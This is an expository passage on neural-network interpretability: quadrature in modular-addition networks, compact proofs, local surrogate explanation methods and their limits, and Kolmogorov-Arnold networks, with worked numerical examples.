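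Quadrature estimates an integral by a weighted sum of function values. Each neuron supplies one thin rectangle under the curve. The neuron's phase sets the rectangle's position, its contribution at that phase is the height, and the size of its weights sets the width.

### Two plus two with eight neurons

A 12-hour clock with j = 1 shows how few neurons the method needs. Let a = b = 2, so that k = 30°, s = 60° and cos(k(a−b)/2) = 1. Space eight neurons evenly, at phases 0°, 45°, 90° and so on. Four of them are on. For the right answer, c = 4, they contribute:

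| Phase φ | Neuron: cos(60° + φ) | Output weight: cos(120° + 2φ) | Height |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.500 | −0.500 | −0.250 |
| 225° | 0.259 | −0.866 | −0.224 |
| 270° | 0.866 | 0.500 | 0.433 |
| 315° | 0.966 | 0.866 | 0.837 |

The heights add up to 0.795. Each rectangle has width 2π/8, so the estimate is 0.625, about 6% below the exact value of 0.667. The same calculation gives 0.555 for c = 3, 0.527 for c = 5, and less for the remaining hours, so the network answers 4.

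For other inputs, the estimate for the right answer can be up to 18% off with eight neurons and up to 4% off with sixteen. In Yip and colleagues' main network, the average gap between neighbouring phases at frequency 12 was 0.054 radians, which implies about 116 neurons. If their phases were evenly spaced with equal widths, the error would be about 0.001 of the integral's average size. The measured error was 0.05 at this frequency and ranged from 0.03 to 0.05 across the four frequencies.

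The phases are far from evenly spaced. The gaps between them had a standard deviation of 0.049, almost as large as their mean, as expected for phases scattered at random. But random phases with equal widths would typically give an error of about 0.3, so the trained neurons must balance one another in a way that can't be seen from the gaps alone.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this balance in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*. They trained simpler networks with p = 23 and 512 ReLU neurons, and found the same doubled phases. Among neurons with the same frequency, the averages of cos φ, cos 2φ, cos 3φ and cos 4φ, and of the matching sines, were all close to zero. A quadrature rule is exact on slow waves when such averages are zero, which is possible even with quite irregular points. For neurons that square their input instead of applying ReLU, three evenly spaced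 phases already give a sum exactly proportional to cos k(a+b−c). The integral is therefore a convenient way to calculate the sum, but the method does not require a very wide network.

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that even with random phases, a network of ReLU neurons answers correctly with a probability that tends to 1 as the number of neurons grows. Each neuron has independent random phases for a and b, and its output phase is their sum. Barron's proof averages randomly drawn neurons in much the same way.

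*Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) constructs a ReLU network that does modular addition another way, by expressing the required products through squares and approximating each square with seven straight pieces. It needs 36p neurons, or 2,124 for p = 59, about four times as many as Yip and colleagues' networks had. Either construction would prove that the task is possible, but the doubled phases are evidence that training found the one that uses numerical integration.

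He and colleagues also explain how the regularities arise. A neuron starts with a random mixture of frequencies. During training, the frequency with the greatest initial strength and the best-aligned phases grows fastest and comes to dominate the neuron. Their proofs mainly concern neurons that square their input, though they extend part of the analysis to ReLU.

### A proof cheaper than checking every input

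The integral explanation might fit only by coincidence, so Yip and colleagues tested it with a method from Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. The method turns an explanation into a proof about the trained network, then measures how much computation the proof takes and how strong a guarantee it gives.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers without feed-forward layers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Running a network on all 17 million inputs proves its exact accuracy, 99.92% on average, but this takes about 10^14 operations and requires no understanding of how the network works. A proof can skip an input only if an explanation of the network gives a reason why that input must behave like others the proof covers. These transformers attend more to larger numbers, mostly regardless of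 position, and copy what they attend to. A proof that used part of this knowledge took about 34 million operations and guaranteed 95% accuracy. Proofs that used more of it took about two million operations, but the best of them guaranteed only 70%.

A proof that needs little computation does not by itself show understanding, because one can always prove with no computation that accuracy is at least zero. Among proofs that needed similar amounts of computation, however, the guarantee was stronger when the proof's simplifications were closer to the real weights. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a test of both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation. The test can be too harsh, because when nobody knows why small errors cancel, the proof has to assume that they combine in the worst way. Gross and colleagues found that the resulting error bound can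 exceed the real error by orders of magnitude.

Checking every pair in Yip and colleagues' feed-forward layer takes 3,481 × 512 × 128 multiplications, or about 228 million (each neuron takes in 128 numbers). They aimed for a number of operations proportional to the number of weights plus the number of inputs, a sum of about 69,000. The quadrature makes this possible. The curve that the rectangles approximate depends on a, b and c, but its slope never exceeds 2. At a distance x from a neuron's phase, the top of its rectangle is therefore at most 2x away from the curve. Adding up these errors over all the rectangles gives one bound that holds for every a, b and c, without running the network on any of them. A further term accounts for output phases that are not exactly twice the input phases.

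| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual relative error | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Proven bound | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

A bound below 1 is somewhat informative, since estimating every integral as zero gives a relative error of 1. But the bounds are 10 to 16 times the actual errors, mostly because the proof adds up the errors as if none cancelled. In fact, a rectangle that is too high on one side of its phase is usually too low on the other. Even for 116 perfectly spaced neurons, this method could only give a bound of 0.20, while the actual error is about 0.001.

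A sharper test could use the balance among the phases. The neurons' response is a sum of waves that quickly weaken as their frequency rises. One could calculate how well the phases cancel for the first 50 waves and bound the rest, which together add less than 0.05 to the relative error. The amount of computation would still be proportional to the number of neurons, and how tight the bound is would depend on the trained phases.

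The proof also covers only each neuron's main frequency and part of the ReLU's effect, and it leaves out the biases and the connection that carries the embeddings past the feed-forward layer. Yip and colleagues list these gaps among their future work. They have therefore not proved that the network answers correctly, and for now the only way to show that is to run it on all 3,481 pairs.

### Help for opposite numbers

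One of the omitted parts turned out to matter. The pizza formula fitted the network's scores with an R² of 0.86, but the clock formula did better, at 0.98, even though constant attention rules out the usual way of forming a clock's products. To find out why, Yip and colleagues split the ReLU in two:

ReLU(x) = |x|/2 + x/2

For the |x|/2 part alone, the pizza formula fitted with an R² of 0.99 and the clock formula with 0.85. So the neurons do run the pizza algorithm, and the x/2 part changes the result.

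At the main frequency, the x/2 part integrates to zero. But nearly every neuron also responds weakly to twice its main frequency, with a phase of about 2φ + π. The x/2 part passes this weak signal on, and summing over the neurons adds a small multiple of

−cos k(a−b) · cos k(a+b−c)

to the scores. For opposite numbers such as 9 and 3 on the clock face, cos k(a−b) is −1, so this term favours the right answer exactly where the pizza score vanishes. For equal numbers it has the reverse effect, but there the pizza score is at its strongest. The scores therefore depend less on a − b and look more like those of a clock. Zhong and colleagues had already seen extra circles at twice the main frequencies and suggested that they compensate for this weakness. Yip and colleagues showed how individual neurons do it.

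### Beyond one task

The other 150 networks mostly confirm the account. In 100 of the 151, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights, and in another 27, the two frequencies differed in fewer than ten neurons. The 100 networks used 358 frequencies in total, and the quadrature errors were below 0.1 for 82% of the frequencies.

But these networks all had the same design. When Zhong and colleagues varied the amount of attention, only 34% of their one-layer transformers met a strict criterion for arranging the numbers in clean circles. With two to four layers, between 6% and 12% did. Most of the others also solved the task, and the quadrature does not explain how.

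*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clocks and pizzas both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders after several divisions. With p = 59, for example, a neuron of frequency 15 responds similarly to numbers about four apart, so it roughly tracks the remainder after division by four. This account is compatible with the quadrature, because it describes how a network combines its frequencies, while the quadrature describes what the neurons do within each one.

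Yip and colleagues call their general method the infinite-width lens. It treats a wide layer as a sample from an integral, as theories of networks with one hidden layer also do. The method yields an explanation only if the neurons can be lined up along a single variable, so that each contributes nearly the same as its neighbours on every input, and if the integral has a known formula. In modular addition, symmetry provides both. Adding 1 to both a and c keeps a correct equation correct, and, as Zhao explains, this shift only rotates a number's position on each circle by a fixed angle. Nobody knows a comparable symmetry that would line up the neurons of a network that recognises dogs. Yip and colleagues call the method highly labour-intensive and say it needs automated tools to be practical.

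Some related tasks have the same kind of hidden symmetry. Multiplying numbers modulo 7 amounts to adding exponents if each number is written as a power of 3. Since 3² leaves remainder 2 and 3³ leaves remainder 6, the product of 2 and 6 is 3⁵, which leaves remainder 5. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) finds that a transformer trained on modular multiplication adds such exponents with a clock. Waves also appear when addition is only part of the problem. In *Assign and Add* (2026), a neuron in a model trained on a compositional arithmetic task almost perfectly matched a theoretical wave of frequency 11. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) examines a model that receives two numbers as images and draws their sum, and finds that its feed-forward layer contains the products of waves that a clock needs.

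Language models learn ordinary addition from text, with no fixed modulus p. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) finds that three of them represent numbers on a helix, which turns like a clock hand but also rises, so 7 and 17 can share a position on the circle but differ in height. In the model it examines most closely, feed-forward layers 14 to 18 combine the helices for a and b into one for a + b, and later layers read the answer from it. The paper concludes that the models use the clock algorithm.

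This evidence shows where the addition happens but not how individual neurons carry it out. Based on the work on small networks, if the neurons in layers 14 to 18 perform a quadrature, many of them should follow a single frequency, with phases that balance around the circle and an output phase equal to the sum of the phases for a and b.

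## Replacing a network with a function people can read

Tracing a computation through individual neurons takes a lot of work, even for a network that only adds small numbers. It is quicker to fit a surrogate, a simple function that people can read, to the network's outputs without examining the neurons. The network is then the target function, and approximation theory can help us judge how well a straight line, a short rule or a formula reproduces it.

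Users often want to understand a single decision, such as why a bank's model refused a loan, so many methods fit the surrogate only near one input.

### Eight methods in one framework

Researchers developed these methods for different reasons, including game theory and the wish for cleaner pictures. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight popular ones share a single recipe. Let f be the network and x₀ the input of interest. The method changes x₀ at random by some ξ, compares f with a simple function g at the changed input, and chooses the g with the smallest average loss:

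g* = argmin over g in G of E_ξ[ ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ) ]

In all eight methods, the class G consists of linear functions, so an explanation is a list of weights, one for each input. The methods differ in how they change the input, which defines the neighbourhood, and in whether the loss compares outputs or slopes.

SmoothGrad, for example, adds normally distributed noise to x₀ and compares slopes. A linear function has the same slope w everywhere, so the loss is the average of |∇f(x₀ + ξ) − w|². The w that minimises this is the average slope,

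w = E[∇f(x₀ + ξ)]

which is how SmoothGrad defines its explanation. C-LIME uses the same noise but compares outputs, and with enough samples it gives the same weights. As the noise shrinks to zero, both methods return the ordinary gradient at x₀.

The three-neuron network from the discussion of linear regions shows how much the neighbourhood matters. Its output is

F(x, y) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) − 2·ReLU(x + y − 1)

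and at the input (0.8, 0.7) it equals 0.5. The weights in the table follow from the definitions of the methods.

| Method | Change to the input | Loss compares | Weights for x and y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla Gradients | Noise close to zero | Slopes | −1, −1 |
| SmoothGrad | Normal noise, here with standard deviation 0.5 | Slopes | −0.58, −0.60 |
| C-LIME | The same noise | Outputs | −0.58, −0.60 |
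| Gradient × Input | Scale the whole input by a factor close to 1 | Slopes | −0.8, −0.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | Scale the whole input by a factor between 0 and 1 | Slopes | 0.27, 0.23 |
| Occlusion | Set one input to zero | Outputs | −0.2, −0.3 |
| KernelSHAP | Set random groups of inputs to zero | Outputs | 0.3, 0.2 |
| LIME | The same, but favouring small changes | Outputs | Depend on how strongly it favours them |

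KernelSHAP gives each input its Shapley value, which is the change in the output when that input is restored from zero, averaged over all the orders in which the inputs could be restored. Restoring x first raises the output from 0 to 0.8, and restoring it after y lowers the output from 0.7 to 0.5. The Shapley value of x is the average of +0.8 and −0.2, which is 0.3.

The methods even give weights with different signs. Near (0.8, 0.7), raising x lowers the output, so the gradient with respect to x is negative. But the output is higher there than at (0, 0), so KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients give positive weights. Gradient × Input ranks x as more important than y, while Occlusion ranks y higher. Each method describes the network over a different set of inputs, so their answers can differ without any being wrong. Han and colleagues use this to explain why methods often give conflicting explanations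 of the same prediction.

They propose a sanity check for choosing among the methods. If the network is linear, the explanation should recover it. For f(x) = 5x at x₀ = 3, the methods that add noise return 5. The others return 15, the weight times the input, because their surrogates are functions of the scale factor or the on-off pattern, not of x. A small change to the loss fixes this, but setting inputs to zero has another weakness. For f(x) = sin πx at x₀ = 3, the method uses only f(3) and f(0). Both are zero, so the explanation is zero, even though f oscillates between those points.

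Han and colleagues therefore recommend added noise for continuous inputs and zeroing for yes-or-no inputs. They find none of the eight methods suitable for inputs with several discrete values. Their check can rule out a method, but passing it is weak evidence for the method, because people seldom need help understanding a linear function.

The framework doesn't cover every popular method. For example, DeepLIFT can give different explanations for two networks that compute exactly the same function, so it cannot be approximating that function.

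### A line that fits only nearby

Suppose a network computes f(x) = x² for inputs from 0 to 4, and we want to explain its output at x₀ = 1. The gradient there is 2, so the tangent line is 2x − 1. This line differs from f by (x − 1)², which is at most 0.01 for inputs within 0.1 of x₀. But at x = 4, the line gives 7 while the network gives 16.

No other line solves the problem. The best line for the whole interval is 4x − 2, which is off by 2 at x = 0, x = 2 and x = 4. At x₀, it gives 2 instead of 1, so it explains the output there poorly.

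Han and colleagues prove a general version of this, which they call a no-free-lunch theorem for explanations. Let d(f, G) be the smallest worst-case loss over all inputs that any simple function in G achieves. In the example, d(f, G) is 2 when loss is measured by absolute error. However well an explanation g* fits f in one neighbourhood of x₀, its largest loss in some other neighbourhood is at least d(f, G).

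Since d(f, G) is the smallest worst-case loss in the class, the worst-case loss of g* must be at least d(f, G). To complete the proof, we choose the input where g* has its largest loss and let the new neighbourhood consist of random points on the straight line from x₀ to that input.

The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. d(f, G) is the approximation error of the class G with the network as the target, so the theorem restates the fact that a simple function cannot match a complicated one everywhere. The second neighbourhood may cover the whole input space, so an explanation could be accurate in every neighbourhood that matters to its user. The theorem also gives no estimate of how far from x₀ the explanation remains accurate.

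The accompanying experiment is more useful in practice. Han and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers to predict life expectancy from 20 facts about a country, then explained its predictions for 100 test cases. To test each explanation method, they altered the inputs it ranked as least important and measured how much the prediction changed. When they set these inputs to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input did best. When they added normal noise instead, SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients did best. A test can favour a method because both change the input in the same way, so a high score on one benchmark is not evidence that a method is better in general.

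Surrogates need not be local or linear. In *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024) study when a yes-or-no classifier can be approximated by a small decision tree, which classifies an input through a short series of simple tests. They measure the explanation's complexity by the tree's depth.

In *How to Explain Neural Networks*, Dong and colleagues (2021) use approximation theory to define interpretability. They first apply their definition to a fully connected network, then propose such networks as universal interpreters for any other black box. Universal approximation makes this possible in principle, but a network that approximates a black box is helpful only if people can understand it better than the original.

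### When an explanation carries information

A surrogate can fit a network perfectly and still be useless, just as a bank's statement that its model refused a loan is accurate but doesn't explain the refusal. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) therefore ask, in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, how much an explanation narrows down what the network might be.

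Günther and colleagues start with a class of functions that the recipient considers possible. The recipient learns the prediction f(x₀), which leaves only the functions with that value at x₀. The explanation then excludes every function that would have received a different explanation. They call an explanation informative if the functions that remain form a less complex class than before. Excluding a few functions is not enough, because the rest may still behave in any way.

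Their measure of complexity is how well a class can fit random labels. Draw n inputs x₁, …, x_n from the data distribution, and toss a coin for each to get a label σᵢ of −1 or 1. The Rademacher complexity of a class is

R_n = E[ largest value over f in the class of (1/n)·Σᵢ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

If the functions take values between −1 and 1 and can match any labels, this quantity equals 1. If the class contains a single function, it equals 0, because a fixed function's agreements and disagreements with coin tosses cancel on average.

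Suppose inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 1, and the recipient knows that f is a straight line through the origin with slope between −1 and 1. For n = 1, the line that best fits the label has slope 1 or −1 and scores |x₁|, which averages 1/2. An explanation that reveals the gradient at 0 leaves only one possible line, so the complexity falls from 1/2 to 0.

If f can be any differentiable function with values between −1 and 1, the complexity is 1 both before and after the explanation. It is 1 before because such functions can pass through any labels at the random points. It stays 1 because any function that fits the labels can be made to match the explanation's gradient at x₀ by changing it only in a tiny interval around x₀. A slope of 1,000 that lasts for a millionth of a unit changes the output by only 0.001. The random points almost never fall in the interval, so the function fits the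 labels as well as before. A similar narrow spike between samples limits how accurately any method can recover a network from its values.

For gradients to be informative, the gradient must change slowly as well as the slope being limited, because a limited slope could still change abruptly right next to x₀. If the slope never exceeds α and the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, then at a distance r from x₀ the function lies within βr²/2 of the line that the gradient describes. Without the gradient, the recipient would know only that the function lies within αr of f(x₀). The gradient therefore narrows the range only when r is less than 2α/β. With α = 10 and β = 10,000, that means only within 0.002 of x₀, so an explanation can count as informative and still reveal very little.

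Günther and colleagues prove similar results for other kinds of explanation. An anchor is a rule that x₀ satisfies, such as "income above 50,000 and no missed payments", together with the share of inputs satisfying the rule that get the same decision as x₀. A counterfactual is an input that gets a different decision than x₀.

| Explanation | Not informative about | Informative about |
|---|---|---|
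| Gradient | All differentiable functions | Functions with limited slope and curvature |
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | | Trees of any depth |
| Some counterfactual | Trees of any depth, all differentiable functions | Trees of limited depth |
| The nearest counterfactual | | Trees of any depth, all differentiable functions |

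The result for SHAP is surprising because, unlike a gradient, a SHAP explanation depends on the function far from x₀, though only through the function's average and its values at inputs that share at least one coordinate with x₀. A deep tree can match the labels at the random points using tiny boxes around them that avoid these inputs. Even for a sum of separate functions of each coordinate, where SHAP exactly recovers each coordinate's contribution, the explanation is uninformative if those functions can be arbitrarily complicated.

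The explanations that don't assume simplicity cover a whole region. An anchor without exceptions guarantees the same decision throughout a box, and the nearest counterfactual guarantees it throughout a ball around x₀. In practice, programs usually search for a nearby counterfactual without proving that it is the nearest.

This leads to the remedy that Günther and colleagues propose for gradients, which is to report a radius r and a number δ along with the gradient and to guarantee that

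|∇f(x) − ∇f(y)| ≤ δ·|x − y|

for all x and y within r of x₀. The network then stays within δ|x − x₀|²/2 of the line throughout that ball. For f(x) = x² at x₀ = 1, the explanation would be a slope of 2 with δ = 2, and for r = 0.1 it guarantees an error of at most 0.01. They prove that such an explanation is informative even if the recipient knows only that the function's slope is limited.

Someone still has to establish the guarantee. For a ReLU network, one can choose r smaller than the distance from x₀ to the edge of the linear region containing it, since the gradient is constant within that region. But these regions can be very small in a large network, and a guarantee over a larger ball would have to account for changes in the gradient where regions meet.

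### Trained networks are not arbitrary functions

These theorems compare the network with every function in a class, which is a severe standard when the class contains all differentiable functions. Engineers learn a great deal from testing a network on a million inputs, but knowing its exact outputs at those inputs would also leave the complexity at 1, because an arbitrary differentiable function can take any values between them.

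The definition has the opposite problem for a developer who has the weights. The weights leave only one possible function, so no explanation counts as informative. Yet the developer may have no idea why the network refuses certain loans. Günther and colleagues argue that their results also apply to developers who debug their own models, but this seems doubtful, since a developer may need help understanding a function that is already known.

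Evidence about training places real networks between these extremes. Spectral bias and weight decay both favour functions that vary slowly, so a network is unlikely to have a slope of 1,000 within an interval a millionth wide. But adversarial examples show that a real network's output can change sharply over short distances. Günther and colleagues cite studies in which the gradients of ordinary image classifiers look like noise, while those of classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples often make sense to people. These findings fit their result that gradients are informative only when slope and curvature are limited.

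The appropriate class also depends on who receives the explanation. A rejected applicant cannot inspect the model, and research cited by Günther and colleagues shows that a company can build a model whose explanations always look harmless. The applicant therefore has little reason to assume the function is simple. Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions, and Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that current local methods would satisfy it. For this use, I think they are right to demand a guarantee over a region.

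Researchers can also use an uncertain explanation as a hint. In 2021, Alex Davies and colleagues trained a network to predict one property of mathematical knots from others. They scored the inputs by their influence on the prediction, found that three mattered most, and worked with mathematicians to develop a new theorem. Its proof holds whether or not the scores described the network correctly.

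### Networks made of curves

Instead of explaining a network afterwards, one can build it from parts that are easy to read. A function of one variable is a curve that anyone can plot, and a theorem from the 1950s suggests that curves are enough. Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold established that every continuous function of n inputs between 0 and 1 has the form

f(x₁, …, x_n) = Σ_{q=1}^{2n+1} Φ_q( φ_{q,1}(x₁) + … + φ_{q,n}(x_n) )

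where every Φ and φ is a continuous function of one variable. This is an exact formula, not an approximation. A function of two inputs needs 15 curves, and a function of 100 inputs needs 20,301. The number of curves grows only like 2n², so the theorem appears to remove the curse of dimensionality.

*Representation Properties of Networks* (Girosi and Poggio, 1989) calls Kolmogorov's theorem irrelevant for networks that learn, because the inner curves φ are extremely rough and the outer curves Φ depend on the target in a way that no fixed list of parameters captures. Some roughness is unavoidable. If smooth curves with a common bound on their derivatives could build every target of a given smoothness in high dimensions, a short list of spline coefficients would describe each target accurately, which would contradict the lower bounds on how many bits such targets require.

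Kurková (1991) replied in *Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Relevant* that a network only has to approximate the curves, which sums of sigmoid neurons can do. Kurková also derived an upper bound on the number of neurons needed. This restores universality, but approximating rough curves still takes many neurons.

In *KAN*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) revived the idea as a practical design, the Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN). Each connection in a KAN has its own adjustable curve, usually a cubic spline on a grid, and each node adds up its inputs. Gradient descent adjusts the splines. Liu and colleagues concede that the curves in the original theorem may be too rough to learn. They therefore allow more layers and any number of nodes, expecting that most functions in science are smooth and have a sparse compositional structure.

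They tested this on the function

exp( ½·[sin(π(x₁² + x₂²)) + sin(π(x₃² + x₄²))] )

A three-layer KAN can follow the formula directly, with squares in the first layer, sines in the second and the exponential in the third. In an experiment, it learned smooth curves, while a two-layer KAN, as in the original theorem, learned some wildly oscillating curves and began to overfit as the grids became finer.

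Liu and colleagues also prove an approximation rate. If a KAN with sufficiently smooth curves represents the target exactly, then cubic splines with G grid intervals per curve achieve an error of at most

C·G^(−4)

for a constant C. Doubling the number of intervals therefore divides the bound by 16, whatever the number of inputs, although C depends on the representation and can grow with it. The assumption carries most of the weight here. Kolmogorov and Arnold's theorem guarantees a representation but not smooth curves, so it does not supply what the rate requires. A smooth KAN is instead a case of compositional sparsity, in which addition is the only part with more than one input.

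### Formulas recovered from data

To obtain a formula, Liu and colleagues first train a KAN with a penalty that pushes most of its curves towards zero, then remove the nodes that no longer matter. A user matches the remaining curves by eye with known functions, with suggestions from the program if necessary. For each match, the program fits numbers a, b, c and d so that c·h(ax + b) + d is close to the curve, where h is the chosen function. Further training adjusts these numbers.

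A network trained on data from exp(sin πx + y²) started with five hidden nodes, and pruning left one. The three remaining curves looked like a sine, a parabola and an exponential. After further training, the program returned the original formula with π rounded to 3.14, and the error fell to the limit of numerical precision. It is important to check the error after replacing the splines with named functions, because each function approximates its spline and small mismatches could add up.

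A correct formula may still look unfamiliar. KANs learned to multiply by combining squares, as Yarotsky's deep networks do, and to compute x/y as exp(log x − log y), so a reader has to recognise these formulas as multiplication and division. The same function can have several such formulas, just as a target function can be built from small parts in several ways.

These examples came from known formulas. The knot data of Davies and colleagues were a more realistic test because nobody had an exact formula for them. A KAN with 17 inputs, one hidden node and about 200 parameters predicted the property correctly in 81.6% of test cases, compared with 78% for the original network, which had about 300,000 parameters. Because the KAN had only one hidden node, its prediction depended on a single sum of 17 curves. The largest curves belonged to the same three inputs that Davies and colleagues had identified,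 and a KAN with only those three inputs still reached 78.2%.

Liu and colleagues then trained 200 KANs to look for other relations among the knot properties. They found three groups of related properties and acknowledge that mathematicians already knew all three. They also report that KANs ranked second to last on GEOBENCH, a benchmark for recovering formulas from data. They attribute the low ranking to the flexibility of KANs, which can fit data well without any simple formula. A good fit therefore isn't enough to show that a readable formula exists.

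### Comparisons with ordinary networks

On five artificial targets with known smooth representations, the error of KANs fell almost as fast as the theory predicts, while the error of ordinary networks fell more slowly and soon levelled off. On one target examined more closely, the average error fell only as G^(−3), because a few inputs had much larger errors than the rest.

The advantage was smaller on other tasks. On handwritten digits, the best KAN reached 98.2% accuracy and an ordinary network of the same shape reached 97.9%, but a KAN that accurate took more than 400 seconds to train, compared with about 8 for the ordinary network. On an equation that describes phase transitions, a KAN had an error of 0.0034 after 2,801 seconds, while an ordinary network trained for the same number of steps had an error of 0.15 after 478 seconds. With ten times as many steps, the ordinary network took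 4,766 seconds and its error fell to 0.00039. Which one looks better depends on whether one compares them by steps or by time, and on how long one trains them.

*KAN or MLP* (Yu, Yu and Wang, 2024) compared the two kinds of network more broadly, with matching numbers of parameters or arithmetic operations. The comparison covered standard machine learning tasks, images, sound, text and symbolic formulas. Ordinary networks generally did better on everything except the formulas. One would expect this if KANs have an advantage when smooth curves and sums can express the target compactly.

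In a theoretical comparison, Wang, Siegel and colleagues show that KANs and ordinary networks can each reproduce the other. A spline with G grid intervals is a sum of about G simple units based on powers of ReLU, so an ordinary network can reproduce a KAN by using that many units for each curve. The two designs therefore differ less in what they can compute than in the resources they need, how they train and how they group their parameters. The grouping matters most for a reader, because a curve is easier to interpret than a list of weights.

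Researchers have since tried many other families of curves, partly because splines are slow to compute. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026), a paper on structural bias and the curse of dimensionality, cites versions with rational functions, wavelets and Chebyshev polynomials. *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* lists work from 2026 on bell-shaped curves and grids that adapt during training. Comparisons with ordinary networks have also become more specialised, and *Sample-Efficiency of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) cites studies on noisy functions and small datasets.

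A better family of curves may speed up training, but it does not reduce the number of curves to read. The handwritten-digit KAN with 100 hidden nodes has 79,400 of them. Each is easy to plot, but nobody could follow how they combine. KANs are readable when the target has a short formula or depends on few inputs, as in the knot data. In those cases, an ordinary network may also be easier to explain.

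A small KAN could also serve as a surrogate for an ordinary network. Researchers could train it on the network's outputs over a stated region of inputs, convert its curves into a formula, and report the error on new inputs from that region. The explanation would then cover more than a single point, as Günther and colleagues recommend, although a small error on samples doesn't guarantee a small error throughout the region. If the error stayed large until the KAN had thousands of curves, this would be evidence that the network has no short formula of this kind in that region.
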